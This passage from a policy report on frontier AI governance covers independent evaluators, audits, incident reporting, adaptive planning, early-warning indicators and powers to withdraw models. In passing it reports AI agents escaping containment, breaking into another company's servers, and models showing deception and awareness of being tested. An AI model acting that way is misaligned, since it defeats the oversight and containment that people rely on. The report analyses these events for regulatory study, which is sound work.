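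The METR and Redwood inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows how much an inquiry's terms matter. OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Outsiders would know much less without their findings about the agents. But the investigators could not establish what OpenAI knew and when, which is probably the first thing a regulator would ask.

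In the autumn, the leading companies began to accept "embedded" evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines them as qualified independent evaluators with employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff such access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

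| Evaluator | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | Government body | Publishes some findings |
| METR and Redwood, on the OpenAI breach | 18 days of activity; nothing on the company's response | Outside groups, on terms agreed with OpenAI | Published a report |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | Outside nonprofit, present by agreement | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
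| Four assessors at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope for each | Outside organisations, present by agreement | Publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR also works inside OpenAI, so a very critical report about one company might make the other less welcoming. This may never happen, and dismissing METR after a critical report would look terrible, but evaluators will still know that their access depends on two or three companies.

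The EU AI Office is deciding which evaluators should count as independent. In July 2026, experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposed system for scoring them. Under the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators need knowledge of the field and skill in testing, and must be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. A second workshop, in January 2027, will deal with embedded evaluators, including how long a company may delay a report, whether evaluators should have a cooling-off period, and whether a report should state what the company has removed and whether the removal affects the conclusions. Disclosing removals would be a small burden on companies, and it would let readers ask about the missing passages. A regulator may be able to demand them.

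### What auditors would check

An evaluator tests a model or investigates how a company works, while a compliance auditor usually checks whether the company did what it promised. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit, which KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes as a compliance audit. A company with a vague safety framework may pass such an audit more easily than one with a precise framework, because there is less for the auditor to find wrong.

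California considered mandatory audits but dropped them. SB 1047 would have required them every year. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a draft of SB 53 would have done the same from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, now believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Audits might have exposed the weak containment beforehand, but only if the auditors had thought to check the internal service through which the agents escaped.

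Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that minimum standards for internal controls under the White House accord are due by 31 January 2027. That is a month after the deadline for the six companies to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards the auditors are supposed to apply. Since the accord is voluntary, what an auditor may see and publish will depend largely on its contract with the company. The accord could still do some good quickly, because Illinois' audits are more than a year away and no other state requires such audits.

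### Silence, small staffs and unread reports

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify that companies comply. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 largely confirm this. Voluntary disclosure also puts candid companies at a disadvantage, because describing failures attracts more scrutiny than staying silent. When KQED reported on the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. This was poor evidence that the others had had none, and Meta made its own disclosure within weeks.

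Companies may also avoid creating information that they would have to share. SB 53 requires summaries of "any" assessment of risk from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to send. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for these assessments. They would also extend incident reporting to surprising behaviour and security failures, even when no one is harmed, and let an agency adjust the list of reportable incidents as it learns. This rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. But "surprising" is a matter of opinion, so a company could avoid filing a report by claiming that it had expected the behaviour.

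Regulators need more staff to read more reports. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the EU's powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is three for each of the 12 developers that Epoch AI listed above the EU's compute threshold in mid-2025. The whole AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Companies compete for the same experts. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to California's emergency office, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

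Incident reports need to reach an agency that can act on them. California's emergency office is allowed but not required to pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what agencies can share from companies' internal assessments, because a state emergency office is poorly placed to handle a threat to national security. They would also let American agencies exchange information with the EU, which the AI Act permits if both sides sign a confidentiality agreement.

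Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is incomplete. They reply to critics that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that governments will make better rules once they have more evidence and a stronger system for checking it. This is a good defence of starting with disclosure but a weaker one of the current incident rules, because the most important evidence of 2026 reached the public without them.

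The law's public duties have worked better than its confidential ones. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that in September a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including ones for loss of control. The allegation may be wrong, but outsiders could make it only because OpenAI had put its commitment in writing. The incidents have also changed some minds about regulation. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but by August it was asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

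California still has to settle several practical questions that Singer and colleagues raise, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The answers affect one another. For example, a lower reporting threshold would have caught the Hugging Face breach but would also bring in many trivial cases, so a small office would need a quick way to find the few that matter. Singer and colleagues also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Progress inside a company could then be so fast that a quarterly summary describes a model the company has already replaced.

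## Planning for many futures and revising the rules

A government learns what has already happened from incident reports and audits, but it still has to decide what to prepare for, and to change its rules when the evidence surprises it. Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top of the list. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "predict-then-act". The alternative is to look for actions that would help in many possible futures, and to choose signposts, which are measurements that lead planners to change course when they pass a set value.

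### Choosing without a forecast

Suppose a government can afford only one programme against AI emergencies. A biosecurity programme would prevent 90% of the damage from a biological attack but only 10% of the damage from anything else. A general response team would prevent 60% in every case. If all emergencies are equally damaging and the next one has a probability p of being biological, the biosecurity programme prevents 10% + 80% × p of the damage on average. It does better than the team only if p is above 62.5%. A government with good evidence that p is that high should choose the biosecurity programme, but one that cannot defend any estimate of p has a good reason to choose the team, because the team's result does not depend on p.

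Decision making under deep uncertainty is a family of methods for making such choices before anyone agrees on the probabilities. Planners have used it for US defence, bank supervision and Dutch flood protection. The Dutch case is the easiest to follow, because much of the country lies below sea level and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out the method in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). It works roughly like this:

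1. Planners set a goal, such as keeping each resident's yearly chance of dying in a flood below one in 100,000. They also list what they can't predict, mainly the sea level and the flow of the rivers.
2. They describe a wide range of futures without deciding which is likeliest.
3. They test each measure, such as a higher dike or a storm barrier, in every future, and find the conditions in which it would no longer meet the goal.
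4. They work out which measures can follow one another and which would rule out others.
5. They start with measures that are useful in most futures, and keep later ones possible, for instance by leaving land free for a wider dike. This protects option value.
6. They choose signposts and decide which measure each one will set off.
7. They monitor the signposts and revise the plan regularly.

A signpost must give enough warning to put the next measure in place. If a storm barrier works until the sea has risen by 50 cm, and a replacement takes 20 years to plan and build, planners need the warning at least 20 years before the sea reaches that level.

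| Rise per year | Barrier works for | Start on the replacement once the sea has risen by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 100 years | 40 cm |
| 10 mm | 50 years | 30 cm |
| 20 mm | 25 years | 10 cm |

Planners therefore need to watch the rate of change as well as the level. Both are much harder to measure for AI than for the sea, because abilities can jump between models and a model may hide what it can do.

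### What Britain's risk assessment leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues use Britain as their main example of predict-then-act. They say its National Security Risk Assessment, a classified ranking of possible emergencies, excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly likelihood below one in 100,000. Government documents show that this description was roughly true of an older method but is now partly out of date.

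The older method is in an undated government document, apparently from 2019, that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published. To be included, a risk had to be a credible possibility within two years, which generally meant at least a one-in-100,000 chance in the next year. For an attack, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability and that Britain was vulnerable. They could also leave a risk out because "there is not enough evidence to be able to assess it", although they kept such risks under review. The document states the likelihood threshold inconsistently, since it also gives one in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is one in ten million.

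The rule about missing evidence is probably a bigger obstacle for AI than the likelihood floor. Many experts would put the chance of an AI catastrophe well above one in 100,000, but they cannot support their figures with the kind of data officials wanted.

A House of Lords committee criticised the two-year horizon of the government's risk assessment in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Roger Hargreaves, who ran the assessment, defended the horizon on the grounds that officials can describe a risk in more detail over a shorter period. The committee also doubted the assessment's rankings, because estimates of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. On Britain's current five-band scale, a risk with a likelihood between 0.6% and 6%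 could fall into any of three bands.

The committee wanted a five-year horizon, with an additional 15-year assessment for slow, unlikely or especially serious risks. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed to assess some risks over up to five years but kept two years for malicious risks, which they considered too uncertain beyond that. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) confirms that this is still the rule, because malicious threats "can change much more quickly". Fast change makes long forecasts less reliable, but an attacker who cannot make a weapon today may be able to with a model released in three years, and some defences take longer than that to build.

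The UK government now assesses AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens the country. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, uses scenarios and maps of how risks affect one another, because estimates of probability and impact work less well for such problems. The entry on AI covers misuse, bias, job losses and a possible arms race, but does not mention loss of control. The officials responsible for each sudden risk must also show how AI could make it worse, so AI-assisted cyberattacks get attention. A model that escaped its developer's control would fit this system badly, because it would be a sudden emergency caused by something the government treats as a slow trend.

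### Influenza plans and COVID-19

Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and officials were confident in their plans. But they expected a new disease such as a coronavirus to cause up to 100 deaths. In January 2023, the opening speaker in a House of Lords (2023) debate put Britain's Covid-19 death toll at about 211,000.

Officials had assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other diseases that spread through the air, according to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*. This was reasonable because such diseases all spread quickly between people in close contact. But people without symptoms could pass on COVID-19, which made mass testing much more important than the influenza plan had allowed for. Britain had too few tests and stopped testing in the community in March 2020.

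Preparing for a wider range of diseases would have helped only up to a point. In 2016, officials rehearsed a large outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, and learned lessons about quarantine and protective equipment. They also rehearsed an influenza pandemic that year, but the Lords committee found that the government had not carried out the central lessons by 2020. Part of the failure was therefore that nobody used the existing scenarios to prepare laboratories, build stockpiles and set clear lines of command.

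The government has since replaced the influenza scenario with a more general one. The 2026 guide assumes an unknown disease that causes illness in up to half the population, and gives it a 5% to 25% chance of occurring within five years. Under the older system, officials also prepared for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, so that system was not purely predict-then-act.

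### Planning for AI crises by capability

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to plan for AI crises by asking what they would need to be able to do in one. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, who would notice, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers would that agency need? Planners can answer these questions without knowing how likely the scenario is.

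The scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber threats. Within each group, the researchers chose three two-valued features and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether few or many actors have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already begun to improve itself. Working through the combinations is meant to prevent the planners' own worries from dominating. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for emergency planning, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities it built.

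The result is a library of 28 scenarios and a list of 65 capabilities. Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed system. For every scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions about a capability: whether it meets a need, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

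A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings:

| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No regret | meets a need, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects |
| Decisive only | scores 3 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects |
| Do no harm | scores at least 2 for effectiveness and 1 for side effects |
| Load-bearing | has no substitute and scores at least 2 for effectiveness |
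| Worst case | passes the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

A capability's final score is the share of scenarios in which it passes. Under most of the rules, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries scored highest. If this result holds up, a government could begin with those two before deciding how cautious to be. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilisation passed in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed systems passed in 32%, the highest share.

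These rankings are illustrative. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of outside experts. They write that they hold the specific ranking "lightly". They also found that loss-of-control scenarios can require up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, a result that could also change once someone rates the other 52.

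The method also has a bias that more raters would not remove. Counting every scenario equally favours measures that help a little in almost every scenario, as coordination does. It also reintroduces probabilities, since a library with twice as many cyber scenarios would in effect give cyber threats twice the weight. The method has no signposts, so it identifies what a government should be able to do but not when it should start paying for the more expensive items.

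Britain already has some of what it would need to try this. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June 2026, describes five possible near futures. The chief scientific adviser called them "not predictions" but a shared baseline for planning, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Each of the pilot's scenarios fits at least two of the five futures, though they generally fit the one with very fast progress better than the slow one. The government also assessed 23 of its general emergency capabilities in 2026, so it mainly lacks a link between that assessment and the AI scenarios.

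### Legal tools for changing a rule

A plan that changes course at signposts needs laws that can change too. Lawmakers have several ways to arrange this.

A review clause requires officials to reconsider a law by a certain date. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It also requires the Commission to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. These reviews end in a report or a proposal, which lawmakers may ignore.

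The Commission can change the EU's training-compute threshold through delegated acts, which are faster because the European Parliament and the member states normally have only three months to object. But lawmakers must decide in advance which details the Commission may change this way, and the Commission may be slow to use the power. It has still not changed the threshold, despite a long dispute.

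California relies on annual recommendations that its Department of Technology must make starting in 2027. Elected lawmakers keep full control but have no deadline for responding.

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a rule unless lawmakers renew it, whereas most rules stay in force until lawmakers repeal them. This gives opponents of a rule a guaranteed chance to argue against it, but it can also end a useful rule by accident. A US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it in time, and it was not revived until November. Expiry dates are particularly risky for rules against rare disasters, since several years without a disaster will look like evidence that the rule is unnecessary.

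### A hundredfold change in two years

METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to handle a task if it succeeds half the time. At that rate, task length would double 6.67 times in two years, growing about 100-fold.

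| Time between revisions | Growth if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years | 102-fold | 11-fold |
| 4 years | About 10,000-fold | 116-fold |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave the seven-month rate at the start of the year as the average since 2019. A lawmaker who used it for a two-year plan would have expected about a tenth of the growth that the newer rate implies, which shows how quickly a careful forecast can go wrong.

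Public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued for two years, they would reach 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. The trend may not continue, and most of METR's tasks involve software. Danger also doesn't grow in proportion to task length, and a model that can work longer may be no better at helping a novice make a pathogen. But loss of control requires, among other things, that a model can work independently for long periods, so the trend is a reasonable signpost for that danger.

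The arithmetic of the storm barrier applies here too. If a law takes two years to pass and lawmakers want it in place before models can do year-long projects, then at the rate of progress METR currently measures, they must start when models can do tasks of about 20 hours. That puts the signpost at about 1% of the level they are worried about, when the danger will seem remote to many people.

Agencies can move faster than legislatures. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that public bodies review their AI rules every three or six months and tighten some controls automatically when a certain ability or pattern of incidents appears. The rules are meant to remain usable whether progress slows, continues or speeds up. Nobody has tested this framework, and quarterly reviews would be hard for a small agency already short of experts. But even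 a six-month cycle would keep the change between reviews to about threefold.

### How the EU used revision to delay

Governments can loosen or postpone adaptable rules as well as tighten them, though advocates of such rules often assume that governments will tighten them as dangers grow. In 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) explains that the amendment moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027. The deadline for systems built into regulated products moved back a year, to August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, six days before the original August 2026 deadline.

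One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and enforcing duties that nobody had fully explained would have been unfair. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, still considers the changes "more cosmetic than real", because Brussels postponed the rules without fixing them. Companies that had prepared early also paid for work they could have postponed, so others may decide to wait next time.

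The Digital Omnibus also made the Act stricter by banning apps that use AI to create fake nude images of people, starting in December 2026. The ban addresses a harm with identifiable victims. The postponed duties include human oversight of high-risk systems, one of the few protections against officials gradually losing the ability to do their work without AI. One amendment doesn't prove a pattern, but political pressure would probably favor rules against harms with identifiable victims, because people don't yet know whether they will be among those harmed in ten years.

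### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s considered dust from unpaved roads the most serious problem with cars. By the time congestion and pollution were obvious, people had arranged cities and jobs around driving.

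The evidence dilemma is about when to make a rule. Collingridge's dilemma adds that the rule may no longer work by the time the evidence arrives. A regulator could rewrite its rules on open-weight models in a week and still be unable to recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Adaptable rules therefore depend partly on whether the technology can be changed too. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out badly. For AI, this could mean releasing a model in stages, or requiring a hospital that uses AI to keep enough trained staff to work without it.

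His dilemma is less severe if people learn about a danger before they become dependent on the technology. Researchers found signs of deception in AI models, and signs that the models could tell when they were being tested, while the companies could still retrain or withdraw them. The dilemma is more severe for job losses and dependence, which may be hard to measure until they are widespread.

### Less certainty for companies, more discretion for officials

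Frequent changes to a rule invite repeated lobbying and make it hard for companies to plan, which is part of the case for leaving the EU's compute threshold alone. Small firms also can't afford lawyers to follow every revision. Adaptable rules give officials more power, because an agency that can move a threshold can decide which companies to burden, with less public debate than a new law would get.

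These are real drawbacks, but fixed rules also provide less certainty than they seem to. The EU set its deadline for high-risk AI in law two years in advance, then changed it in the final week. A rule that changes by a published method may be easier to plan for. For example, many countries raise their tax thresholds in line with inflation, and few businesses consider this arbitrary. But AI has no equally trusted index, and METR warns that the abilities it tracks are becoming harder to measure.

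Lawmakers can limit an agency's discretion by setting a range within which it may move a threshold and requiring it to publish its reasons and give companies notice. But notice delays changes to the rules. At METR's rate, task length grows tenfold during a one-year notice period. A reasonable compromise is to keep basic duties such as testing models and reporting incidents stable, and let officials adjust the thresholds and the list of abilities to test for. Companies would then know roughly what work to expect, even if they didn't know which models would need it.

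### Early-warning indicators borrowed from banking

A government that wants to revise rules at signposts needs something to measure. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes indicators modelled on bank supervision. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly examined banks one at a time and missed risks building up across all of them. Mehta thinks AI oversight has the same weakness. For example, if the same trick defeats the safeguards at two companies in one month, each company sees only its own problem.

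Under the proposal, companies would report dangerous abilities and security failures in their internal AI systems to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each report to a group of specialists with a plan ready. The clearinghouse would also track three measures:

- **Compute at risk** multiplies a model's effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
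- **Red-team hours** count the time experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and for deeper access. An hour with full access counts as 1, and an hour using only the public interface as 0.2. For equally independent testers, 250 hours of the first kind are therefore worth more than 1,000 of the second.
- **Alignment robustness** scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

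Worse scores would lead to stricter controls, such as isolated networks or more audits. A "surge index" would track how fast compute at risk was growing across the leading companies, along with results from tests of dangerous abilities and long tasks. When the index rose, officials would have to decide publicly whether to tighten the rules for everyone, much as bank regulators do when lending grows unusually fast.

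The focus on the whole industry is valuable because a company's own safety framework can't provide it. But the main measure, compute at risk, scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system seen so far. If every company's models became twice as autonomous at the same time, their scores would stay the same, and the measure would miss the shared build-up it is supposed to detect. The tests of long tasks would probably catch it, so they should perhaps be the main indicator. Compute at risk would also rate a powerful model in a sealed test environment as almost harmless if Mehta didn't set a minimum score for reach. That minimum is sensible, given that OpenAI's agents got out of such an environment in 2026.

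The comparison with banking has limits, several of which Mehta acknowledges. Accountants can check a bank's capital, but nobody can audit an AI system's abilities in the same way. Markets constantly judge a bank's risk, and a central bank can lend in a crisis, but AI has no equivalent of either. Mehta would also relax the controls when progress slows, partly so that they survive changes of government. Relaxing controls makes sense for banks, whose exposure falls as they lend less, but a dangerous model remains just as capable when progress slows.

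Companies could also manipulate the scores. Banks did this with their own risk estimates, until regulators limited how far those estimates could fall below a standard calculation. Mehta suggests similar standard tables for AI, along with outside audits. Officials might misuse the clearinghouse, such as by spying on companies or punishing those out of political favour. Mehta therefore wants strict limits on how officials use the data, and wants the system to expire unless lawmakers renew it.

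Nobody has tried any of this yet. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot with simulated emergencies, and the US agencies that would run it have no power to demand reports. The indicators are not reliable enough to trigger legal duties automatically. They would still be worth collecting, because officials can't recognise an unusual surge without several years of ordinary figures to compare it with.

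## Powers to halt training, block release and withdraw models

Signposts and incident reports help only if someone can act on them, and sometimes the right action is to stop a model. By December 2026, the European Commission had the power to take a general-purpose model off the EU market but had not used it. No US federal law gave any official a similar power designed for frontier models. OpenAI had twice halted some of its training voluntarily.

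### Four ways to stop a model

"Shutting down" a model can mean any of four acts, which have different effects.

| Act | What it stops | Reversible? | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping training | Further gains in ability | Yes, from a saved copy | The partly trained model, which staff can use and thieves can steal |
| Blocking release | Use by the public | Yes | Use inside the company |
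| Restricting use | Certain users, tools or requests | Yes | Everything else the model does |
| Withdrawing the model | All use through the developer's servers | Yes | Advice the model has already given, and any copies other people hold |

If a government stops a model by mistake, it can let the company resume, although the company will have lost time and revenue. It may not be able to correct a failure to stop a model, most clearly when the company has published the weights.

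Withdrawal works only while people use the model through servers that the developer controls. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Nobody keeps a register of who has copied the file, so the developer can't trace and recall copies the way a carmaker recalls faulty cars, and the copies run without contacting the developer. People also retrain, compress and merge open-weight models, so a search for the original file would miss many modified versions.

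Once a model's weights are published, a government could still forbid companies to use them, but that would not stop an attacker who already had a copy. So blocking release is the last of the four acts that fully works for an open-weight model. A developer can make the decision about release easier by first offering the model through its own servers for some months, then publishing the weights only if nothing alarming happens.

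### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act's enforcement powers, in effect since 2 August 2026, apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they run roughly from mild to severe:

1. The Commission can demand documents and information. Refusing is enough to earn a fine.
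2. It can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk.
3. It can request corrective measures. These include steps to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
4. It can request that the company restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
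5. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for ignoring a request under steps 3 or 4.

The €15 million maximum fine applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, and losing the EU market could easily cost more than that.

So far, the Commission has used only the first of these powers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, describes supervision before then as very cooperative.

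OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's break-ins by their agents. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission's requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

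In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

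This is slow compared with how quickly companies replace their models, but a regulator that withdrew a model before establishing what had happened would probably lose in court. Several civil society groups and researchers want the Commission to be ready to use every power it has, up to withdrawal and fines. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they also ask the EU to build the capacity to check what companies tell it, such as how much computing power they use. Without that capacity, a regulator that requests information mostly gets the company's own account.

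### Are unreleased research models covered?

The AI Act's exemption for research and testing probably meant that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach, and it may limit the Commission's other powers too. The main model involved was an internal research model, so some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over any of the matter.

The exemption is sensible because developers need to find out whether a model can hack before they sell it, and a law that punished them for dangerous test results would encourage them to test less. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. An escape does not meet that definition, even if agents attacking another company's servers were arguably operating in the real world.

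Other arguments against the exemption are stronger. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. Recital 97 of the Act partly supports this warning. Under the recital, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for next year's commercial model might well be essential to a product.

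The Commission could also focus on the company rather than the research model. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models that pose systemic risk, and Article 55 requires them to assess risks that may stem from the "development" of such models as well as from their sale and use. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this argument, the Commission wouldn't have to show that the research model was on the market. A court would still have to reconcile this duty with the exemption, and none has yet.

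The scope of the exemption matters most for harms that would begin inside a company. Andrš points out that AI systems would often build their successors internally. If the exemption covers these systems, the Commission's powers begin only at release, when a dangerous model may already have spent months helping to design the next one. Even if it doesn't, the power to withdraw a model from the market is of little use when the model was never released, so the Commission would have to rely on corrective measures and fines.

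### What an imminence test does to long-horizon harm

A law that lets officials stop a model has to specify how bad the danger must be, how sure they must be of it, and sometimes how soon it must arrive. Timing was the main issue in a Washington dispute in October 2026, after Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and to meet California's thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

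Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a model that could help a skilled group make a biological weapon. Officials know of no such group, but they estimate a 2% chance each year that one will use the model to kill more than 50 people. The chance of such an attack is then about 18% within ten years but only about 0.17% within 30 days of release, and it stays the same in each later month until an attack happens. Officials can foresee the danger but may never be able to show that an attack is about to occur. If they do learn of a plot, the attackers will already have the weights, and an order against the developer will not stop them.

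The test is less harmful for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because officials could wait for signs of a plot and then have the company cut off access, although they might not see the signs in time. The test makes no difference for gradual harms, such as officials losing the ability to work without AI, because the list of causes already excludes them.

Courts might read "imminent" more broadly. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the US Supreme Court accepted that a danger can be imminent if the threat exists now, even if its effects come later. By that standard, the published weights would be an imminent danger from the day they were released. But the case concerned a different law, and a company facing the loss of its main product would argue for the narrower meaning.

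### Imminence as a limit on arbitrary power

A government could abuse the power to stop a model, which is enough to ruin a company. In March 2026, a federal judge blocked the Trump administration's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar federal agencies from using its products. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), the judge found that the label appeared to be a pretext and that the government was probably retaliating against Anthropic for its speech.

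An imminence test makes it harder for officials to use these powers against companies they dislike. If an official says that a model will enable an attack next month, a judge can ask for the evidence, and everyone will soon see whether the official was right. Nobody can refute a claim that a model will endanger people in 2040, so without the test, an official could always make one. Deep uncertainty about AI would then give officials almost unlimited discretion.

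The draft also protected companies in other ways. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

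Calvin's objection is a good one. A judge who must weigh the harm from acting but not the harm from waiting will tend to wait, and that bias does nothing to prevent abuse. The imminence test is easier to defend, but it protects companies by excluding a class of real dangers. Time limits, written reasons and a quick hearing would also restrain officials, without excluding harms that start late. A law could also require less proof for a short, reversible stop than for a long one, and drop the imminence test for publishing model weights, since nobody can undo it.

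The draft was narrower than many people expected from Anthropic, which had called in June for governments to be able to block dangerous deployments. The company had also said then that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on security, failed containment and automated AI research.

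### The FRONTIER Act

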